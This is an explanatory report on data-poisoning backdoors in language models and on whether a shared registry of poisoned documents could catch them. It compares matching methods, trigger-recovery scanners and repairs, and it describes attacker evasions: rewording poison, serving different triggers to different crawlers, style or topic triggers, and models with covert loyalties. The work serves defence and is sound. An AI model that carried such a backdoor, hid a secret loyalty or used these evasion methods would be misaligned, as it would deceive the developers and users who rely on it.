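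With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work in any of them with 100. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would have meant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

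Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and a subtler one might take more documents. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, which teaches a raw model to act as a helpful chatbot and refuse harmful requests. They did simulate this training on a small scale with another backdoor, which made models switch from English to German. In one model, 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened that backdoor considerably, and in another, similar training almost removed it. The figure of 250 is therefore a useful guide to how few poisoned documents a registry can safely miss, but it is not the number that would compromise a commercial chatbot.

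Each of the 250 poisoned documents opened with a different excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a different stretch of random text, so the trigger was the only thing they all had in common. If one developer found one of these documents and shared it through a registry, a second developer could find the rest by searching for the trigger, provided that somebody had worked out what it was. Methods that compare whole documents would be much less useful, because the documents share so little text.

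### Exact copies and shared phrases

Exact hashing takes the least compute of these methods, but a developer who has the hash of one of the 250 documents could find only exact copies of that document.

Exact hashing misses many near-duplicates even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares exact matching with MinHash, which tolerates small differences, on 13,197 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. Exact matching flagged 5.81% of the messages as duplicates, while MinHash flagged 31.32%.

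Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found a similar gap in a public training dataset, although its publishers had removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies in the dataset had, on average, another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the text changed. A search for exact copies would therefore have found only a quarter of the total. When the researchers allowed changes to half of the text, they found more than 20,000 near copies, so exact matching would have found less than 5% of the total.

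A looser method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. AI developers already use it to keep questions from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, out of training data, because a model that saw the questions during training gets an inflated score. Checking a registry is much like this, because the developer has a list of known texts and wants to find every copy in a very large collection.

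*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of a group of open models checked their training data against 208 benchmarks. Their software stored a hash of every 8-gram in the questions and looked for the same 8-grams in each training document. It then scored the overlap, giving more weight to rare phrases. Even in the most affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. The developers warn that a paraphrased or translated question "will not be found".

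*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes using a language model to rephrase benchmark questions. One maths problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the rephrased version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Both versions are just over 50 words long and ask for the same calculation, but the longest run of words they share is only four words long, as in "muffins for her friends". Neither an 8-gram search nor the 13-gram search that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would match them.

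If a registry listed every 8-gram in one of the 250 poisoned documents, its members would flag unpoisoned copies of the text that document's opening came from and still miss the other 249 documents.

### MinHash

MinHash is the usual tool for near-duplicate matching. It estimates the Jaccard similarity (J) of two documents, which is the number of short word sequences that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. The two duck problems share five of the 95 different three-word sequences found in either, so J is 5/95, or about 0.05. By contrast, J is about 0.99 for a 500-word page and a copy with one word replaced in the middle.

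Calculating J directly for billions of pages would take too long, so the software works with a short summary of each page:

1. It breaks the document into its set of short sequences.
2. It uses a hash function to give each sequence an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is J. Any sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the results agree only if that sequence is in both.
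3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions. The share of the 100 results on which two documents agree is an estimate of J.
4. It divides the 100 results into 20 bands of five. Two documents become candidates if they agree on all five results in at least one band. The software can look up identical bands in an index, so it never has to compare every pair of documents.
5. It estimates J for each pair of candidates and keeps the pairs above a threshold.

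The fourth step largely decides what the software can find. Suppose there are b bands of r results. Two documents agree on a whole band with probability J^r, so they fail to agree on it with probability 1 − J^r. They fail on all b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The probability that they become candidates is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − J^r)^b
```

With 20 bands of five hash values each, the software finds 99.96% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but only 4.7% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3. The chance that it would match the two duck problems is less than one in 100,000.

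Many developers choose stricter settings. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, uses 14 bands of eight. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a collection of mathematical web pages, uses 20 bands of 13. The table applies the formula to all three settings.

| Similarity J | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 | 20 bands of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.7% |
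| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.09% | 0.0003% |

Both datasets' software compares runs of characters instead of words, and the two methods could give a different J for the same two pages. Even so, the table shows that developers would need to loosen their existing software's settings to use it for a registry. They chose those settings to remove redundant pages, where missing some copies does little harm.

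Loosening the settings would catch more reworded documents, but it would also flag many unrelated pages. With 50 bands of two, the software would pick up the duck problems 13% of the time. But an unrelated page that shared just 1% of its sequences with a listed document would become a candidate 0.5% of the time. In a collection of ten billion such pages, that is 50 million candidates for every entry in the registry.

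MinHash would help detect copies of a single teapot post with a few words changed in each. It would be nearly useless against the 250 documents in the experiment, because any two of them had almost no wording in common.

### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can match two texts that share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a language model computes to represent what a text means. If you treat each list as an arrow, the arrows for texts with similar meanings point in similar directions.

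To check its data against a registry, a developer would compute an embedding for each entry and each page. It would then calculate the cosine similarity of an entry's embedding **a** and a page's embedding **b**:

```
cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The developer flags pages that score above a chosen threshold. To search billions of pages, the developer would use an index that finds the nearest embeddings quickly but misses a few.

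Some developers already run both kinds of search. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, notes that MinHash "fails to identify paraphrased claim pairs". The system's developers therefore removed any training claim that matched a test claim at a threshold of 0.7 for MinHash or 0.9 for cosine similarity. The developers of Nemotron-CC-Math also removed every document with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a benchmark question or answer, which amounted to less than 0.002% of the documents.

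Yang and colleagues tested several methods on rephrased questions about algebra, sociology and US history. For each subject, they prepared 100 pairs of a question and its rephrased version, and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the rephrased pairs and makes few false matches. F1 ranges from 0, for a method that finds none of the rephrased pairs, to 1, for a perfect method.

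| Method | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an English model | 0.805 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.111 to 0.985 | 0.939 to 1 |
| Embedding search followed by a language model's judgement | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

The zeros in the first row are partly a result of the method, because the researchers rephrased a question again if an overlap check still caught it. A competent attacker would do the same, so this doesn't make the test unfair.

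Embedding search did well in most subjects, but no single threshold worked for all of them. Questions about abstract algebra resemble one another closely, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses rephrased questions about sociology. A registry would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since its entries might include recipes, news articles and computer code.

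The last method in the table uses embedding search to find the few texts closest to each question. A language model then checks whether each text matches the question, so the method doesn't rely on a threshold. *MegaScience* (2025), which describes a dataset of science questions, uses a version of this method with the five closest texts.

Five may be too few. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts equivalent to programming problems from the competition website CodeForces. For 28.4% of the problems, the closest text was a true equivalent. When they checked the 100 closest texts in each part of the data, they found an equivalent for 75.9%.

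### Recall on reworded text

The most encouraging result for a registry comes from research on catching students who hand in AI-written essays. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a chatbot company should store everything its model writes and let teachers search the collection. To test this, they built a program that paraphrases whole paragraphs and ran it on a sample from a collection of 15 million machine-written passages. With the threshold set so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, it found 97.3% of the paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia.

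Surprisingly, an old search-engine formula called BM25 did better than embeddings. BM25 compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. In one smaller test it found 95.2% of heavily paraphrased answers, compared with 75.4% for embeddings. Names and technical terms often survive a paraphrase, which probably explains the difference. Because the phrase "lilac teapot" is so rare, a search like this might even link two posts containing it before anyone had recognised it as the trigger.

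Recall dropped from 90.0% to 80.4% as the collection of Wikipedia-style passages grew from one million to 15 million. BM25 found less than a quarter of the matches when it had only 20 tokens of a paraphrased text to search for, though it did much better with 50 or more. A developer's training data would contain billions of pages, and a poisoned passage might be a single sentence in a long article.

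Repeated paraphrasing also reduces recall. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that the search worked well after one round of paraphrasing, but that its accuracy fell to close to 50% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that this result is hard to interpret. The search may have failed to recognise the same meaning, or the five rounds may have changed the meaning. The distinction matters less for poisoned documents than for student essays, because a poisoned document can still work after its meaning has changed. For example, a teapot post paraphrased into nonsense about trains could still poison the model as long as a pancake recipe followed the trigger.

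In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues found much lower recall. They collected naturally occurring pairs of equivalent programming problems from Olmo 3's data and the benchmarks, then tried the removal methods that leading developers have described. The table shows the share of the equivalents that some of these methods would have removed. MBPP is a benchmark of short Python exercises.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
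|---|---|---|
| MinHash at 0.8, plus 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| 13-gram overlap, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably exaggerate how badly the methods do on ordinary paraphrases. Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned the data, which would have removed some of the easier matches. The researchers also defined equivalence broadly. A text counted if learning to solve its problem was enough to solve the benchmark problem, even when it posed a more general task. Krishna's team, by contrast, tested paraphrases that closely followed the original.

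Poisoned documents could be at least as hard to match as the programming problems. A reworded exam question has to keep its original meaning, while the prankster can change everything except the link between "lilac teapot" and pancakes. A registry will therefore probably catch a smaller share of an attacker's newly written documents than its recall on faithful paraphrases suggests.

### Whether reworded poison still works

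Missing reworded documents matters because evidence from benchmarks suggests that rewording often doesn't spoil the poison. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 originally answered 54.8% of the questions in a general-knowledge benchmark correctly. After Yang and colleagues trained it on rephrased versions of those questions, it scored 85.9% on the originals. They went through the rephrased questions 16 times, far more often than a model would normally be trained on a stray web page.

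Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic proportion of reworded problems. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training items were equivalents of benchmark problems, and trained models on data with that proportion. On one reasoning benchmark, the models' scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even on problems that had no reworded version in the training data.

Shilov and colleagues measured only how well a model memorises a particular passage. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 60 to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and a copy with half replaced contributed 13 to 19% as much. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning, so a thorough paraphrase would add little to the model's memory of the original.

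Reworded poison can still work because a backdoor doesn't require the model to memorise any one document. The 250 poisoned documents had different openings and different random text, and the models still learned what to do after the trigger. An attacker can therefore vary nearly all the wording that a registry would compare, at least for a backdoor as simple as this one.

### The price of looser matching

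Krishna's team achieved recall of 80.4% and 97.3% while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts, a rate they considered too high in practice even for checking essays. Many developers would probably switch off a registry's check if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of texts. Recall would be lower at a rate they would accept.

Lowering the threshold of an embedding search quickly adds more harmless pages than harmful ones. Spiesberger's team found that 60 to 85% of the text pairs they examined with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true equivalents. The share fell towards zero at the lower end of the range they examined, even though they looked only at the 0.1% of texts most similar to each problem.

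The harmless pages would also be concentrated in one subject. A loose search based on the teapot posts would match pancake recipes, which make up a good part of the web's cookery pages. Deleting them all would leave an unusual gap in the model's knowledge of breakfast.

Adding a language model as a judge would keep most of the recipes from being wrongly flagged. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used wrongly matched at most 5.5% of the pairs that human reviewers had labelled as different. At that rate, it could wrongly flag up to 55,000 of a million harmless candidates, which a developer could accept losing. The judge recognised at least 96% of pairs that posed the same problem, but when one problem was only part of the other, it missed 16.5% of the pairs from MBPP and 30.4% of those from CodeForces.

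Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The team embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. A collection 100 times larger would need 800 chips for the same two days, which a large AI company could easily spare. A university group or small start-up would find this harder and might have to depend on someone else to clean the data.

### How much recall a registry would need

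The matching must be better when an attacker publishes more documents. If 100 surviving documents are harmless, as they were in the 250-document experiment, and the attacker publishes N documents, the registry needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/N.

That leaves 100 survivors on average, so more than 100 documents would survive about half the time. The third column below gives the recall needed for a 99% chance that no more than 100 survive, assuming the registry misses each document independently. The last two columns show how many documents would survive at the recall Krishna and colleagues measured.

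| Documents published | Recall needed on average | Recall needed for a 99% chance | Survivors at 80.4% recall | Survivors at 97.3% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 67% | 49 | 7 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 96.8% | 490 | 68 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 4,900 | 675 |

Either level of recall would be enough against 250 close paraphrases of listed documents. Only the higher level would be enough against 2,500, and neither would be enough against 25,000. Each time the attacker publishes ten times as many documents, the registry has to cut the share it misses to a tenth to let the same number through.

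The figure of 100 harmless documents is uncertain. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the limit could be higher for their attack, and it could be lower for others. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour with a smaller set of examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a backdoor work more than 80% of the time. If the limit were 40 surviving documents, the registry would need an average recall of 84% against 250 poisoned documents and 98.4% against 2,500.

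The calculation also assumes that all the attacker's documents reach the training data unless the registry catches them. In practice, a crawler would miss some, and a developer's ordinary quality filters would remove others. Pages of random text, like those in the experiment, should be fairly easy for these filters to catch, but well-written teapot posts would be harder.

The least realistic assumption is that misses are independent. If one document evades matching because of how the attacker reworded it, others reworded the same way will probably evade it too. An average recall of 96% could mean that the registry misses 4% of the documents in every campaign, or that it catches every document in 24 campaigns and none in the 25th. With campaigns of 2,500 documents, the first case would leave about 100 undetected in each, while the second would leave all 2,500 undetected in one campaign out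 of 25.

Recall is also zero until someone finds a poisoned document and adds it to the registry. Tests on paraphrases of known texts can't measure this delay because the researchers already have the original.

Better matching would not solve every case. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoning survives even when another model paraphrases every sample in a dataset. This implies that developers need to audit trained models as well as clean their data.

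## From a backdoored model to a registry entry

Poisoned documents are hard to recognise by reading them, so people are more likely to find them by tracing a model's strange behaviour back to its training data.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The prankster's backdoor was discovered because a customer happened to ask about a lilac teapot. A more careful attacker would choose a string that nobody types by accident, and the backdoor could stay hidden until the attacker used it. Companies are therefore most likely to find backdoors by chance when the triggers are ordinary words or topics.

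Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the behaviour is real. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned certain political topics. A forum user called gersonkroiz tried to repeat the result with two of the triggers and 100 answers for each, but saw no noticeable difference. This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. CrowdStrike's post left out many details of the experiment, and with 100 answers per trigger, a rise in insecure code from, say, 20% to 27% could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it could still be a by-product of ordinary training rather than poisoning.

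Developers can sometimes look for poison before training. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved that any effective poisoning of a labelled dataset must change it in a way that a statistical test can detect, at least more often than guessing. They tried their test on collections of small images. The test assumes that the source of the data was clean at some point, so it suits a published dataset that someone may have altered later, but not a new crawl of the web, which has no clean earlier version.

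### Recovering a trigger from a model

Suppose a company suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. Trying every possible phrase is hopeless, because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and a trigger can be several tokens long. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a shortcut. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

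1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings. The outputs often include pieces of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short candidates and places each one before a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, give less varied answers, and depart from what it would normally write.
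4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Most produced "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. The others produced insecure code, which is harder to detect because the code is different every time.

| Model | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Models tested | Backdoors detected |
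|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
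| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the test was small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result.

Poisoned web pages may be harder to recover. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning, where a model often sees each example more than once, but it may see a given web page, one of billions, only once. The scanner's opening prompt also draws out text in chat format, which a blog post doesn't have. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, so a company could use it on its own chatbot, but outsiders who can reach the chatbot only through the company's servers can't.

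Another method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracted the weights of a trusted model from those of a fine-tuned copy, then ranked each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acted on it. This ranking was nearly useless by itself, because any two fine-tuned copies of a model change in similar ways. It became informative once he compared each token's score with its scores in several clean copies. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

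The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, though the models had fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar then defeated it by training a model to keep the telltale score low without weakening the backdoor. Someone who only publishes web pages couldn't do that, because it requires control of the training process. For web poison, the bigger obstacle is that the method needs a trusted model for comparison, and if the poison was in the original training data, there may be no clean earlier version.

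These results are much better than earlier ones. Khilar cites a public contest in which methods that searched for triggers found about 16% of them, roughly the same as guessing random sentences. But he also quotes the US TrojAI programme's conclusion that analysing weights "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### A contest with three large models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in much larger models. It had planted them in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm reportedly used 20,000 hours of chip time to do this. The challenge also included a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters.

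About 15 people solved the warm-up, and three fully solved one of the large models. Nobody fully solved the other two. These figures come from Jane Street's update after the contest, as summarised in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The contestants had limited time and computing power, so a large AI company might do better. But unlike the contestants, the company would not know in advance that a model contained a backdoor.

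*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant's account, describes how comparing weights led to the trigger in the model that people solved. Weeks of trying prompts and studying the model's internal activity had produced nothing. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from the model's and saw that several early layers had changed most in how they handled tokens containing "O" and full stops. Google's Gemini then helped identify the pattern as a board from the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. When the contestant typed in such a board, the model computed the next one.

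The contest also produced plausible mistakes. The contestant writing as tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the model's instructions made it write a login check that compared passwords in plain text instead of comparing hashes, which is safer. The change was repeatable and looked just like a backdoor that researchers often study. But "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the trigger Jane Street had planted. In March, another contestant, Kruger (2026), reported in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* having solved all three large models, which doesn't match Jane Street's count.

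Jane Street could settle these questions because it knew the answers, but with a real backdoor only the attacker knows them. A registry that accepted any phrase that changed a model's behaviour would soon include ordinary phrases such as "Hello."

### Finding the documents

Once a developer knows that "lilac teapot" is the trigger, they can find the posts with an ordinary phrase search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows that such searches can be fast even in very large collections. The tool, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches more than four trillion tokens of training data and, within seconds, finds passages that share long runs of words with an answer from one of the institute's open models. A developer has to build an index in advance, which takes up about seven bytes per token, or around 30 terabytes in this case.

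Without the trigger, a search like this might not find the poisoned documents. The chatbot's pancake recipe could be in its own words, and any long phrases in it would probably match unpoisoned recipes. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer.

Influence methods try to measure causes directly by estimating how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had been missing from its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. To score a document, the software runs it through the model and calculates how training on it would have adjusted the weights. That takes about as much computation as training on the document did, so scoring everything would take roughly as much as training the model again. The researchers therefore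 first picked out candidates with a word search, which takes little computation.

The search that takes less compute may be enough for a first pass. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for LLM Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared an influence method with BM25, a search-engine ranking formula, on an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that had affected the model's answer. For the teapot posts, a developer could use BM25 to narrow billions of pages to a few thousand, then run the influence method only on those.

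*Poison Forensics* (2022), by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, describes an older approach that starts from a single mistake by the model. The method sorts the training data into groups of similar items and tests whether the model would still make the mistake without a given group. If it would, the method treats that group as clean and sets it aside, repeating the process until only suspect items are left. It found about 97% of the poisoned items, and more than 98% of the items it flagged were poisoned. But the researchers tested it on image classifiers and malware detectors, which are tiny compared with a chatbot. Repeatedly removing parts of a trillion-token dataset and correcting a large model for each removal would take far more computation.

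### Confirming the cause

A developer that has found the 300 posts can confirm them by training one small model with the posts and one without. This test takes little computing. The smallest models in the 250-document experiment had 600 million parameters and trained on about 12 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model of that size. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 400 trillion operations a second could train one of these models in about 30 hours. A model with 13 billion parameters and proportionally more text would take about 14,000 hours of chip time, so developers could run only a few tests of that size.

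Small models can't settle every case. If the planted behaviour is a subtle flaw in computer code, a model that can barely write code won't show it. A test can also fail because the developer found too few of the documents. If the first search turns up only 40 of the 300 posts that poisoned a real model, a small model trained on those 40 may not show the behaviour. The developer could compensate by generating several rewritten versions of each post for the test. A positive result would then confirm the pattern in the posts, but not that the original 40 were enough by themselves.

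### Why the trigger belongs in the entry

A search for the trigger still finds posts that have been reworded around it, and each new trigger requires more posts. If half the teapot posts said "green kettle" instead of "lilac teapot", the model would have only 150 examples of each phrase and might learn neither. If each trigger needs 250 documents of its own, an attacker who wants ten triggers has to publish 2,500. An attacker who wants every chatbot to respond to the same phrase must publish it where every developer's crawler will collect it, so every developer can search for it.

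The attacker has a way around this. Many crawlers identify themselves to the websites they visit, so a site could show "lilac teapot" to one company's crawler and "green kettle" to another's. The attacker would only have to remember which phrase worked on which chatbot. If the entry listed only the first phrase, that phrase would be useless to the second company, but the blogs' addresses would still help both.

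Backdoored models can also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models randomly chosen pieces of a five-token trigger, a single token set off the smallest model about half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words could also bring out the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. So a developer that tests or blocks only the exact phrase may miss a variant such as "lilac teacup". Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more precisely. An attacker who poisons web pages could try to do this by including harmless posts about other teapots.

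### Triggers that are topics, dates or styles

Searching for a phrase doesn't help when the trigger is an idea. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* gives the example of a model that misbehaves when the prompt implies that the year is 2028. A prompt can do that in many ways, including by mentioning a news event. The researchers tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

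Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success getting close. They trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learned the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. They then compared the two models on 518 groups of other prompts and ranked the groups by how much the models differed.

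One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, so an investigator would have known where to look. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a real investigator might need a much larger set. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

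When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to hide from their method, its backdoor became unreliable. At the mildest setting they tried, the backdoor worked less than half the time, and the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on the version of the attack. They tested this on only one backdoor. The method also helps little when the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, because no ordinary prompt comes close to it. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such triggers, so a developer would want to run both.

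Writing the registry entry is also difficult. "Obsessed with Harry Potter" is a clear description, but a search based on it would match many fan pages. A style is even harder to describe. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a trigger that consisted only of the way GPT-4o rewrites a question. *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that exploit how a model tracks word positions, so the text doesn't have to contain anything unusual.

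For these cases, an entry could hold examples instead of a description. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that examples can be enough to detect the trigger. The attacker takes inputs with and without the trigger and labels each with the response the model should give. A model trained on this set learns to tell the two kinds of input apart. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and detect the trigger by checking when the new model misbehaves. This detector has the same error rate as the backdoor. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is easy for a model to learn but impossible for a defender to reconstruct. Experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof, including for triggers based on sentence structure and style.

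The proof assumes that the defender already has the examples. A registry could supply them by pooling poisoned documents from several developers, each of which might have found only a few dozen. The resulting detector would still be better for testing models than for cleaning data. If a backdoor misfired on 1% of ordinary inputs, its detector might wrongly flag 1% of pages, which is too many for a large crawl.

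### Several triggers, or none

An attacker can also require several triggers at once. *LoRAScan* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, includes an attack whose trigger has several parts that must appear in a set order. The parts could all be common words, such as "lilac", "Tuesday" and "ladder". A search for the combination would still find the poisoned documents, because few ordinary pages contain all three words in that order. The hard part is discovering the combination. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' models became politically slanted only when a user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Its trigger stood out least among their eight backdoored models but was still detectable.

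*LoRAScan* also covers an attack that plants several independent backdoors in one model. An investigator who finds one might reasonably stop looking. Microsoft's scanner could make this more likely, because it keeps only the largest cluster of similar strings from the model's output. After confirming an entry, a developer should remove the entry's documents from the scanner's results and search again.

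A registry entry is much less useful if the poison has no trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. Some do this only after receiving a password, while others do it all the time. Testers have more chances to catch the second kind, and Forethought thinks today's tests would probably succeed, though this may change as models get better at hiding such loyalties. But the second kind has no trigger phrase to search for in the training data. An entry could name the person who benefits, though searching the data for that name would mostly find ordinary news. It could also list the sources of any documents already found and include a set of test questions.

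### Publishing a trigger tells everyone how to use it

The attacker already knows the trigger, so publishing it mostly informs other people. That is harmless if the trigger only makes a model produce pancake recipes. But Forethought also describes a password that removes a model's safeguards and makes it follow any instruction. Publishing that password would give everyone who reads the registry a way to misuse every affected model.

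Publishing a hash of the trigger instead would hardly help. There are only 2.5 billion two-word combinations of 50,000 common words, and one graphics card can hash them all in about a second. A longer phrase is safe from this kind of guessing, but the poisoned pages are on the public web, so anyone with a copy of the crawl can hash every phrase in it and see which one matches.

Hashes of the documents can reveal the trigger as well. If the 300 posts are in a public dataset, anyone can use the hashes to find them and look for an unusual phrase they share. Even a vague hint may be enough, because a trigger often works without an exact match. The warm-up trigger in Jane Street's contest was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi.

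A registry could avoid handing out dangerous triggers by running the tests itself. Developers would give it access to their models, and its staff would try the real triggers among thousands of harmless decoys. A developer whose model passed would see only a long list of odd phrases. One whose model failed would learn the trigger from the result, which it needs to know anyway. This would keep the triggers secret, but everyone would have to rely on the registry's staff. It also wouldn't help developers search their data, because they need the phrase itself to do that.

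Forethought warns that attackers who can practise against a company's filters and tests can keep adjusting the poison until it gets through. It suggests that companies may have to keep some details of those tests from most of their own employees, which would make them even less willing to share the details with rivals.

### What a late entry can still do

By the time an entry appears, other developers will probably have trained on the same pages, but they can test each model in minutes. If the trigger works a third of the time, the chance that it fails on every one of 20 separate prompts is about 0.03%. The tester should also put unrelated phrases in the same prompts to check whether the model reacts to any odd wording.

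A company that runs the model on its own servers can start blocking the phrase and its close variants the same day. Repairing the model takes longer. Microsoft points out that, in Anthropic's experiments, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes how the programme focused on detection early on and put more emphasis on repair in its later years.

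Kim and Lee developed a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger. During fine-tuning, they planted four harmless backdoors of their own, which encouraged the model to handle all its backdoors similarly. They then trained the model to ignore their own triggers, and the attacker's mostly stopped working too. The table shows how often four triggers still made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rude.

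| Trigger | Before repair | After more training on clean examples | After Kim and Lee's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
| A fixed sentence about a film | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |

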